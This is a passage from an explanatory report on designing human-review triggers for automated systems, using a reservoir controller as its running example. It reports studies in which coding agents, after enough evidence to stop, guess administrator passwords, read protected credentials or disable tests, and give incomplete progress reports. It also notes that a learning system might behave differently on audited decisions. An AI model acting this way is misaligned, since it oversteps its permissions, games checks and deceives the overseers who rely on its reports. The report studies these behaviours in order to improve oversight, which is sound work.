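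Inferring overconfidence from how rarely a model escalates is indirect, because a model may rarely escalate for other reasons, and several models' escalations didn't consistently follow the stated accuracy. But overconfidence is clearly harmful, because a model that overestimates its accuracy by a constant amount lowers its effective threshold for acting alone by the same amount. Chow's rule sets the threshold at 95% when a review has a loss of 5 and an error has a loss of 100. A model that is overconfident by 10 points would then ask for review only when its true accuracy is below 85%. At 86% it would act alone, with an expected loss of 14, to avoid a review with a loss of 5.

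Better prompts helped, some more than others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also let the models reason more before answering. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
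|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes. More reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less, so its escalation decisions were no better.

Fine-tuning had the largest effect. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data. It learned a calculation, but because the prompt supplied the accuracy, the result doesn't show that the model learned when it is likely to be wrong.

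Without the hint, the fine-tuned model was right about 84% of the time on hotels and loans. It still followed the calculation but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error is 50 times as bad as escalating, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to escalation and making it up does no harm. When an error is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%, so the made-up figure determines whether the model escalates, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The reservoir controller has much the same problem, because nobody gives it the true accuracy of a flood forecast.

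The pattern was different for the moral dilemmas, where the six models tested escalated between 68% and 98% of cases with the hint and between 71% and 100% without it. Someone who thinks people should make such choices might welcome this, but it doesn't show that the models can pick out hard choices. They escalated most cases in the category, and training may have made them reluctant to take sides.

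### Agents that can ask or stop

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built a small controller that guides a language-model agent through simulated tasks with software tools. It is close to a learned consequentialist model in which asking a person is one of the options. At each step the agent can ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. For each available action, the controller predicts the chance of success, the cost of the interaction and the risk of a critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required authorisation. It subtracts the cost and the risk from the chance of success and takes the action with the highest result.

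The team trained the controller by copying the simulation at 1,036 decision points and trying every available action in the copies, which gave 3,115 outcomes. Dam operators can't do this with a real valley, so the controller had better training data than most would have. Even so, it asked for review in only 0.36% of decisions. It performed well below a selector that always picks the best action, and about 45% of the gap came from points where asking would have been best.

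A further test used 24 pairs of situations. In one situation of each pair, the agent could look up the missing fact, and in the other only the user knew it. The controller ranked looking things up above asking the user in all 48 situations. On 89 kinds of task that were new to it, it was no better than chance at identifying the best action. The training data may be part of the problem. When the team repeated the trials, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points, so many of the training examples probably reflected noise.

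The controller raised the agent's overall score on complete tasks by 0.034, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it handed back control after choosing the same kind of action three times in a row. When it intervened throughout, the score fell by 0.071. Critical errors became more common with the improved version in every test for which the team reports them, and less common with the decision rules that lowered the score. Liu and colleagues therefore say their result concerns competence, not safety. An operator who compared only overall scores would have picked the version that made more unauthorised, irreversible changes.

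Other agents find out that they need help and still don't ask for it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change, into 102 software repair tasks. They defined in advance what evidence would show that only outside help could solve the problem. They ran eight model configurations, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of 80 steps.

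When a fault needed outside help, the agents collected enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued until the limit. Some agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such action the team detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

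The agents could already end a task by reporting that they had not verified their work. Adding a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions for its use, reduced the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7%. The share of runs with unsafe requests after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool also caused some premature escalations. In ten runs, an agent gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs used GPT-5.6 Terra.

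Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs where it needed help. The team wrote a monitor for this model that watches the tool outputs for patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, then reminds the model to review what work is still possible. In a separate test, the monitor raised escalations from 16.3% to 42.5% and hardly changed the success rate on tasks without faults (50.3% without it, 49.0% with it). Task success after a script had removed the fault rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Because the monitor only reminds the model, more than half of the blocked runs still ended without an escalation.

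For a reservoir, the comparable case would be a jammed gate. After three failed attempts, the controller may have all the evidence it needs to stop but keep trying, so a rule that calls the engineer after the third failure is safer than relying on the controller to stop. The message should also explain what the controller has already done. When Chen and colleagues had a language model grade the agents' requests for help, nearly all described the fault fully, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress.

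### Models that choose against their own risk estimates

Using predicted damage to trigger human review works only if the model's predictions guide its choices, and with language models they may not. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, present ProtectionBench, a set of 285 short scenarios in which a person or animal faces little risk while a nearby object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy girl is playing in ankle-deep water, and a camera has fallen in beside her. A robot must choose which to deal with first, and the other has to wait 30 seconds.

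Four human raters chose the object in every scenario. The nine models chose the low-risk person or animal in 7% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 79% (Jev 1.13) of responses, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 31%. The models could compare consequences in simpler cases. Every model protected the more vulnerable object at least 85% of the time when the team replaced the person or animal with a sturdy object, and helped the person or animal first at least 85% of the time when they were in real danger.

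The team then took eight scenarios in which models often chose the person or animal, and asked about each side's risk before asking for a decision. Jev often misjudged the risks, but usually chose the object when it judged them correctly. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning switched on, judged the risks correctly in all 64 conversations and still chose the person or animal in 57.81% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the person or animal in fewer than 4% of the conversations in which it had judged the risks correctly, so this pattern does not hold for all language models.

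In another experiment, the team inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning. A sentence giving priority to people or animals over property raised the share of choices for the person or animal by 19 to 38 percentage points in four models. A reminder of the physical facts moved choices towards the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points. The comparison somewhat favours the priority sentence, since it practically states the answer, while the reasoning usually contained the facts already. But removing priority sentences that the models had written on their own also reduced choices for the person or animal, by 10 to 15 points in three Qwen models.

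These results suggest that some language models are not consequentialist in the sense used here, because a rule about whom to protect affects their choices apart from the predicted outcomes. But their choices could still be consequentialist, since a tiny chance that the girl drowns could outweigh a ruined camera, and Li and colleagues asked the models about risk, not about the value of what might be lost. *CORDA*, by Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), tests the question more directly with 90 moral dilemmas, including one in which pushing a person off a footbridge would save five others. Without instructions, nine of ten language models prioritized avoiding direct personal harm over reducing total harm. The models were fairly small, with up to 26 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

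Whether a language model's damage predictions determine its choices matters more to the designer than whether the model counts as consequentialist. If the model predicts damage of 600 for one option and 900 for another, then chooses the second on some other basis, a trigger that compares predictions can't detect this. It is safer for the language model to supply only the predictions and for ordinary code to rank the options and apply the triggers.

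### Correcting the estimates with past cases

The most obvious remedy is to compare predicted damage with actual damage for the schedules that the controller chose. Checking all five schedules in a simulation would miss the optimiser's curse, because the model is right on average across them. For the chosen schedules, actual damage exceeded predictions by about 233 in the example. Adding 233 to the lowest prediction makes the damage trigger fire in about 87% of the storms, up from 28%. This correction is right only for five similar options and would be too large on a night when one schedule is clearly best.

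Smith and Winkler recommend a more general method that combines each prediction with what is already known about similar options. If both follow bell curves, the corrected damage is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(P - m)$$

Here $P$ is the prediction, $s$ is the standard deviation of its error, $m$ is the average damage from comparable options in the past, and $\tau$ is how much the true damage varies around that average. With $m$ at 1,150, $\tau$ at 100 and $s$ at 200, the prediction gets a weight of 0.2 and the past average gets 0.8. This raises a lowest prediction of 917 to 1,103, which triggers review.

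If every option has the same error and the same $m$, the correction changes the number used by the trigger but not the order of the options. It can change the choice when the errors differ. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about the paper, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a precise label of 50. The other nine have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60, but each holds 45 coins. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields five fewer coins than choosing the one with the precise label.

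Other commenters on the essay ask where the starting average should come from. If the past storms were mild and $m$ is 800, the same prediction of 917 becomes 823, so the correction makes the trigger even less likely to fire. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a version of the method reduced bias more than existing methods in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes a 2007 article with a similar method that other researchers had cited only three times in almost 20 years. The method works best with plenty of comparable cases. A reservoir's operators can't estimate $m$ or $\tau$ well from two large storms in a decade, and past data won't reveal a campsite that opened last month.

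### A second estimator that does not choose

The optimiser's curse arises because the same errors determine both the choice and the damage estimate. A designer can therefore use one model to choose the option and another to estimate its damage. If the second model has the same error of 200, but its errors are independent of the first model's, its estimate for the chosen schedule averages 1,150. The damage trigger then fails in 23% of storms, as it would with a single option, instead of 72%. If either model's estimate can call for review, the trigger fails in about 16%.

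The benefit of a second model depends on how much its errors differ from the first model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second model's estimate falls below the threshold in about 43% of storms. At a correlation of 0.8, it does so in nearly 60%. Two models that use the same rainfall forecast and the same map will probably have a correlation closer to 0.8. A simple hydraulic calculation by the water authority might be less accurate than the learned model but still more useful as a check.

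The controller also must not try schedules until one passes the second model's check. If it proposes the five schedules one after another, the chance that at least one gets an estimate below 1,000 is 72%, which removes the whole benefit of the check. When the controller's first choice fails, the case should go to a person.

### Auditing decisions that nobody reviewed

None of these checks tells the operators how often the controller acts alone when it should have called someone. To find out, they can send a random sample of unescalated decisions to a person. No published experiment seems to have tested this for a system of this kind, but the arithmetic is simple. If a share $f$ of the unescalated decisions should have gone to a person, and an auditor always recognises them, then $n$ random audits find at least one with probability

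$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

Ten random audits have a 65% chance of finding a problem that affects one decision in ten, but only a 10% chance of finding one that affects one in a hundred. Raising the chance of finding the rarer problem to 95% would require 299 audits. At 5,000 euros each, they would cost about 1.5 million euros, and a reservoir may not need that many decisions in years. Random audits are therefore more useful for a bank with thousands of payments a day than for a reservoir.

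The operators can improve their odds of catching a serious error by auditing larger decisions more often, for example half of the releases with predicted damage between 700 and 1,000 and one in twenty of the rest. They then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall error rate. An audit after the storm is easier to schedule and can use the actual damage, but only an audit before the release can prevent harm from that decision. In either case, the model should not be able to predict which decisions people will check, because a system that keeps learning might behave differently on those decisions.

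### Triggers that do not use the model

The remaining option is to base the call for review on a fact that the model doesn't estimate. Irreversibility is the best candidate, because a designer can often classify actions in advance. Liu and colleagues classified the tools in their tests as lookups, reversible changes or irreversible changes. Giving the controller this classification as an extra input did not improve its choices, and made it worse at recognising when a reversible change was best. The classification might work better outside the controller, in a few lines of code that block every irreversible action until a person approves it. Liu and colleagues define a critical error as an irreversible action without the required authorisation, so a complete check of this kind would prevent every critical error.

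Every release of water is irreversible, so at the reservoir this trigger would fire whenever the controller tried to open a gate. The operators could combine it with measurable quantities, such as a release above two million cubic metres, a river gauge above a fixed mark, or three failed attempts to move a gate. These don't depend on the rainfall forecast or the model's map. A release of two million cubic metres would reach the lower field whether or not the model accounts for people camping there, and the engineer who gets the call can check whether anyone is there.

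A trigger based on release volume ignores how good the decision is. It would send case 3 of the four storms to the engineer every time, although releasing the water is clearly better than holding it, and it would miss a small release that reaches a poisoned well. Operators can lower the volume threshold to catch more of the dangerous releases, but each reduction means more calls on the nights when the engineer is busiest.

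## How many cases people can review, and what happens while they wait

A threshold for review also sets an amount of work. Suppose the operators extend the controller from one valley to a regional network that makes 1,000 gate decisions a day, most of them small. The gap trigger escalates 6% of the decisions and the damage trigger another 2%, so 80 a day go to a person. At 12 minutes each, they take 16 hours. On a day when a storm multiplies the escalations by five, 400 decisions need 80 hours of review. (At the 5,000 euros assumed for a single storm decision, even the ordinary day would cost 400,000 euros, so a network like this would need much cheaper reviews.)

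If there is always one engineer on duty, the ordinary day's reviews take up two thirds of the available time. But cases arrive irregularly, and some have to wait for the one before. If they arrive at random and every review takes the same time, queueing theory gives the average wait for a single reviewer as

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{u}{2(1-u)} \times \text{length of a review}$$

where $u$ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. On the ordinary day $u$ is 2/3 and the average wait is 12 minutes. With 35% more escalations, $u$ is 0.9 and the wait is 54 minutes. With 50% more, the queue grows for as long as the busy period lasts. On the storm day, the engineer gets through 120 cases and leaves 280 waiting at midnight, which is another 56 hours of work. Keeping up would take four engineers on duty at all times, and more if most of the cases arrived within a few hours. They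 probably would, because one forecast affects every gate and can push many decisions over the thresholds at once.

The engineer then has to choose which cases to review, and it is better to start with those where a review is worth most. Reviewing them in order of arrival would waste much of the time, since some, like case 3 of the four storms, are hardly worth reviewing if the model's error estimate is right.

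### A freight system with both triggers

The closest working example of the two triggers together seems to come from trucking. A carrier that receives an offer of a load has seconds to accept or reject it. A load that looks profitable can still be a bad choice if it uses up a truck that a better-paid load will need an hour later. In a simulated freight market built from public American data, Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Latency-Aware Bid Acceptance under Operational Feasibility*, used a fast learned score for most offers and passed an offer to a slower method in either of two situations:

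- The scores for accepting and rejecting were within a set number of dollars of each other.
- Two or fewer trucks were free in the market where the load started.

The first is a gap trigger. The second works roughly like a damage trigger, because mistakes cost the most when trucks are scarce. The slower method is a computer simulation, not a person. It simulates what could happen after accepting and after rejecting, and picks the choice that earns more on average.

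Widening either trigger can only raise the share of offers that go to the simulation, and the average delay rises with that share. Chandrasekaran varied the dollar margin and kept the truck limit at two. In the table, agreement with the simulation means the profit kept, compared with letting the simulation decide every offer.

| Market | Margin | Offers passed on | Average delay | Profit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
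| Tight | $0 | 28.6% | 6 ms | 97.7% |
| Tight | $500 | 44.7% | 13 ms | 98.2% |
| Tight | $900 | 57.0% | 18 ms | 99.0% |
| Scarce | $0 | 45.4% | 6 ms | 93.7% |
| Scarce | $500 | 59.6% | 12 ms | 98.0% |
| Scarce | $900 | 78.6% | 16 ms | 99.5% |

At a margin of $0, only the truck limit applies. In the tight market, the fast score alone kept 94.2% of the profit. The truck limit raised that to 97.7%, and a $500 margin added only half a percentage point more. The margin mattered much more in the scarce market, where the fast score alone kept 89.3%. Chandrasekaran also tested a mild market with plenty of trucks, where the best simple rule earned as much as simulating every offer.

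The results are encouraging for a cascade of computer programs, but they apply poorly to people. The lightest setting in the table passes on 28.6% of decisions, which for the reservoir network would mean 286 reviews and 57 hours of work a day. The share also rises from 28.6% to 45.4% between the two markets with the same settings, much as the engineer gets more calls in a storm. A simulation can handle the increase, taking a few milliseconds per decision, and its answers are as good on the last offer of the day as on the first.

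### Reviewers who get tired

Most methods for deciding when to defer assume that the person is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that assumption in a system called FALCON. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is usual. Their simulated expert improves briefly while warming up, and then declines according to

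$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{\,k(\rho - m)}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of cases the expert has reviewed so far, $w$ is the chance of a correct answer, $m$ is the number of cases at which the decline is steepest, and $k$ sets how sudden the decline is. In one of the paper's example curves, for a session of 100 cases, the expert is right 90% of the time at the start, almost always after five reviews, about 85% after 37, and 73% after 60.

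FALCON uses the current case and the number of reviews so far to decide whether to refer the case to an expert. Zhang and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning to get as many answers right as possible while keeping the share of cases it refers within set limits. Each referral makes the expert slightly worse at later cases, so the system has to save the expert for cases where help is worth most. On four image collections, including slides of colon tissue, it beat four existing methods whatever share of the images the model handled.

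On one dataset, the model alone was right about 65% of the time, while the simulated experts started at 70% to 90% accuracy and could fall to between 40% and 50% as they tired. A reviewer worth asking in the morning may therefore not be worth asking by evening. If an error counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 5, the system should ask a reviewer who is 90% accurate whenever its own confidence is below 85%. If fatigue lowers that reviewer's accuracy to 73%, the system should ask only when its confidence is below 68%.

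Zhang and colleagues simulated both the experts and their fatigue. The simulated expert is equally likely to misjudge easy and hard images, and never recovers from fatigue during a session. Real engineers take breaks, and the cases that reach them are harder than average.

A simpler simulation asks how much should go to a tiring reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying code, and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. A language model gave most of them a risk score (fixed rules scored the clear cases), and everything above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of judging an action correctly after $\ell$ reviews was

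$$r(\ell) = \max\{0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0, \ell - C)\}$$

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of $C$ reviews, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further review until accuracy reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, accuracy is 50% after 50 reviews and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan tried different thresholds and recorded how many of the dangerous actions went ahead, either because nobody reviewed them or because the reviewer missed them.

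| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that went ahead | The same if everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending between 64% and 72% of actions to the reviewer was safest, and sending all of them let more danger through. The best threshold still sent at least 80 actions to a reviewer who started to tire after 10, 25 or 50. The language model was so poor at spotting danger that even an exhausted reviewer was better than none for the actions it rated as risky. Also sending the actions it rated as less risky used up the reviewer's attention and caught little.

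Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people. That assumption nearly guarantees some version of the result, because a reviewer who gets worse with every case will at some point do more harm by reviewing another harmless case than by skipping it. The percentages depend on the assumed numbers and on a set of actions chosen to be hard, so 64% can't be used to decide how many gate decisions an engineer should see.

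If a capacity of 25 reviews per engineer were realistic, though, more engineers would be needed. The ordinary day's 80 reviews are 16 hours of work, which two engineers could do in eight-hour shifts. With a limit of 25 reviews each, the ordinary day would take four engineers and the storm day would take 16.

### One person and several tasks

An operator can also shorten the queue by letting the system look for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study software agents that work on separate tasks and share one person. Each agent lacks one fact. It can search its records, which takes effort and may fail, or ask the person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer first.

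If the fact is in the records with probability $p$, and a search finds it there with probability $\alpha$, then after $k$ failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

Each failure makes it less likely that the fact is there at all. For a single agent that has nothing else to do, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only two thresholds on the number of failures. The first tells the agent when to ask. The second tells it when to stop searching while its question waits, and the agent reaches it when

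$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) \le c$$

The left side is the expected saving from a further search, which is the cost $\eta$ of the person's answer plus the delay cost $w$ for each of the $1/a$ periods it takes on average for the person to become available. The right side is the cost of the search.

In their example, $w$ and $\eta$ are 1, each search carries a penalty of 0.1, the person is available half the time, $p$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. An agent whose question is pending keeps searching until five searches have failed. When it should ask depends on the penalty for disturbing the person with a notification. If that penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent asks at once and searches while it waits. At 3 it asks after one failed search, at 8 after three and at 60 after six. The controller could similarly put a close decision in the engineer's queue straight away, check the next river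 gauge reading, and withdraw the question if the reading settles the matter.

Two of their results are counterintuitive. An agent that still has other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because the person can answer while it works. And when several agents share the person, no method of scoring each task separately always puts the questions in the best order. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the fact it needs, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably succeed alone and leave the person free for the third task. So doing the most valuable reviews first is sensible but not always best.

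Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and add up the results. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's losses were on average 0.07% higher than the lowest possible, and 18% lower than those from always asking about the most urgent task without searching. The policy was less reliable when the system underestimated how often the person was available, doing about 10% worse in the worst case.

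The person in the model never tires and is never wrong. Whether the person is available at one time also doesn't depend on whether they were available earlier, whereas a storm keeps an engineer busy for hours.

### What the system does while it waits

When the engineer answers too late, the fallback action decides the outcome. The controller could hold the water, take the option that is easiest to change later, or follow the model. In case 3, holding would cause damage of 3,000 and a full release would cause 2,000. Suppose the controller could also make a small release that stays within the riverbed and causes damage of 2,600. The engineer could still open the gates fully or close them afterwards. The second column of figures includes the unmapped campsite, which adds 5,000 to the damage from a full release.

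| Fallback | Model is right | People are camping in the lower field |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Small release | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Follow the model | 2,000 | 7,000 |

Following the model has the lowest expected damage when the chance of a campsite is below 12%, and the small release has the lowest above that. Holding has the highest expected damage of the three unless the chance is over 20%. Many designers would still choose holding because it looks like doing nothing.

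The table leaves out a drawback of following the model as a fallback. If nobody answers, the model's choice is carried out, so the damage trigger would hardly limit the model on a storm day with 280 unanswered cases. An operator who wants the trigger to protect people from the model's confident mistakes will prefer the small release, accepting 600 more damage on most nights to avoid 4,400 more on a rare one.

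Waiting can be the damaging choice even when someone does answer. If each hour of delay costs $d$ and the expected time until an answer is $W$, asking is worthwhile only when

$$\text{value of review} > \text{cost of review} + d \times W$$

In case 2, the engineer's knowledge is worth about 24 and a review costs 5. If each hour of holding makes things worse by 10, the controller should request a review only if the expected wait is at most 1.9 hours. Engineers can easily answer that quickly on an ordinary day, but not when the case is at the back of a queue of 280.

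Delay often does no harm until a deadline and a lot of harm after it. If drawing the reservoir down takes six hours, holding the water is harmless until six hours before the rain. After that, the release can't be finished in time, so waiting for review has the same effect as deciding against a full release. Each case in the engineer's queue should therefore show when an answer would come too late, and the controller should start its fallback just before then. A single deadline for all cases would be too late for some gates and needlessly early for others.

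### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go, and wait until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

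Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Requests rose well above their usual number at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo notes that heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of these stops, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage includes cars that drove on after someone had answered a request, so it doesn't show that the cars could have managed without help.

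The city reported more serious problems. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency reported on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments that a stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and that another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The agency admits that it can't easily separate the harm done by the stopped cars from the harm done by the power cut, and says its staff were too busy to record everything.

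Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one confused car on a quiet street, but it was a bad one when many cars stopped at once at junctions that ambulances needed. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Testing a fallback on one case at a time would miss this problem, because the damage depends on how many cases are waiting.

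Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This is probably the most efficient way to handle a surge with one cause, since one piece of information can replace hundreds of separate answers. At the reservoirs, one ruling from the engineer about how to treat small dams that night could settle dozens of close decisions that depend on the same forecast. The drawback is that the cars now ask less often in unusual conditions, when their judgement is least tested. Waymo's account doesn't include how often remote staff told a car not to go, which would show how much protection the confirmations gave.

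It is also unclear how large a surge the staff could handle now. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January, Waymo's representative blamed the backlog on the spike in requests but refused to give the number of stalled cars, calling it a trade secret. Waymo published the count of stops three weeks later. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* describes a city hearing in March where Waymo's representatives said the company had introduced a system that handles the most urgent problems first, but would not disclose how many remote operators it has per car.

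## Review for the sake of responsibility and law

Most arguments for review so far depend on the reviewer improving the decision. Some people hold that a person must decide certain cases even if the outcome is no better, because someone has to give reasons for the harm and answer for it. In case 3 of the four storms, releasing the water is almost certainly right, and a review is worth about one cent. But releasing it means deliberately causing two million euros of damage. On this view, the people whose land is flooded can demand that someone with the power to refuse make the choice.

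The controller can print its calculation for the farmers, but it can't listen to their complaint, admit a mistake or be dismissed. A defendant expects a judge to give reasons for a prison sentence, and would probably still expect reasons if a formula chose better sentences. Chang wants a person to choose when the reasons don't settle the choice. In case 3 the reasons all favour releasing the water, but someone still has to take responsibility for the decision.

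A critic can reply that the officials who installed the controller could answer for everything it does, so nobody has to wake an engineer for case 3. Much of the dispute is about whether someone must answer for each decision or only for the system that makes it.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give it two necessary conditions:

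- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

They illustrate tracking with a program that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but did it by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The reservoir controller has the same fault if it predicted the damage correctly in every past storm but would open the gates whether or not people were camping in the lower field.

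The usual example of tracing is a drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, officials at the water authority can be responsible for an unreviewed release at three in the morning if they understood beforehand what the controller would do by itself.

Neither condition requires a person to decide each case. The philosopher Peter Asaro, however, thinks control over a weapon requires a human operator to start every attack. Roorda argues that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that commanders understand such weapons well enough for the existing procedures to work. They also think a person's presence is not enough, since an operator who presses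 a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little.

Tracing can fail even when everyone knows their own part. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will allow for those limits, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the reservoir, a modeller may know the map is six months old, and the duty engineer may know she is responsible for the gates. If neither knows both things, nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

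Reviewing only high-damage and close cases could therefore be compatible with meaningful human control. For unreviewed cases, someone must have understood and approved the thresholds. Tracking is harder, because a release with predicted damage of 900 goes ahead even if the campsite is full. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest designers can also change the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. The water authority could close the lower field to campers in the storm season.

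Engineers have tried to measure tracking. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. It scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three people: a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a cyclist who wants space, and a driver who wants to make progress. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car keeps to its own side, and $e^{-0.2d}$ when it is $d$ metres over the centre line, which gives 0.82 at one metre and 0.67 at two. When any score falls below a set minimum, the car plans a new path.

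The method scores the three people's reasons separately, so conflicts between them stay visible instead of being hidden in one total. It involves no human reviewer, although a designer could add one for situations in which no path satisfies all three. Its weakness is that the scores come from the designers' model of what cyclists and drivers want. Suryana and colleagues based the model on research into road users and tested it in simulation.

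### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties for "high-risk" systems, including safety components in the water supply and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The reservoir controller may well be high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the act, limits safety components to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A controller sold to prevent floods would probably count, but one sold only to save irrigation water might not.

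The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
2. stay aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
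4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article has no such rule for other systems, so selective review is lawful in principle.

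Whether these two triggers are enough is a matter of interpretation. The power to override applies in "any particular situation", and an engineer who sees only the escalated storms can't override the others. She would also struggle to notice anomalies in decisions that the controller makes with confidence. A cautious operator would show her every pending decision, let her stop any of them, and use the triggers only to mark the ones that can't go ahead without her. The reservoir may also have no safe state to stop in while the water is rising.

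According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), how to define "effective" oversight is an unsolved problem, as is how to define when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. Courts and technical standards will have to supply the details.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment moved these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The legislators attributed the change partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Some systems that reach the market before the new dates also get a grace period.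 According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment clarifies the scope of this period.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA case

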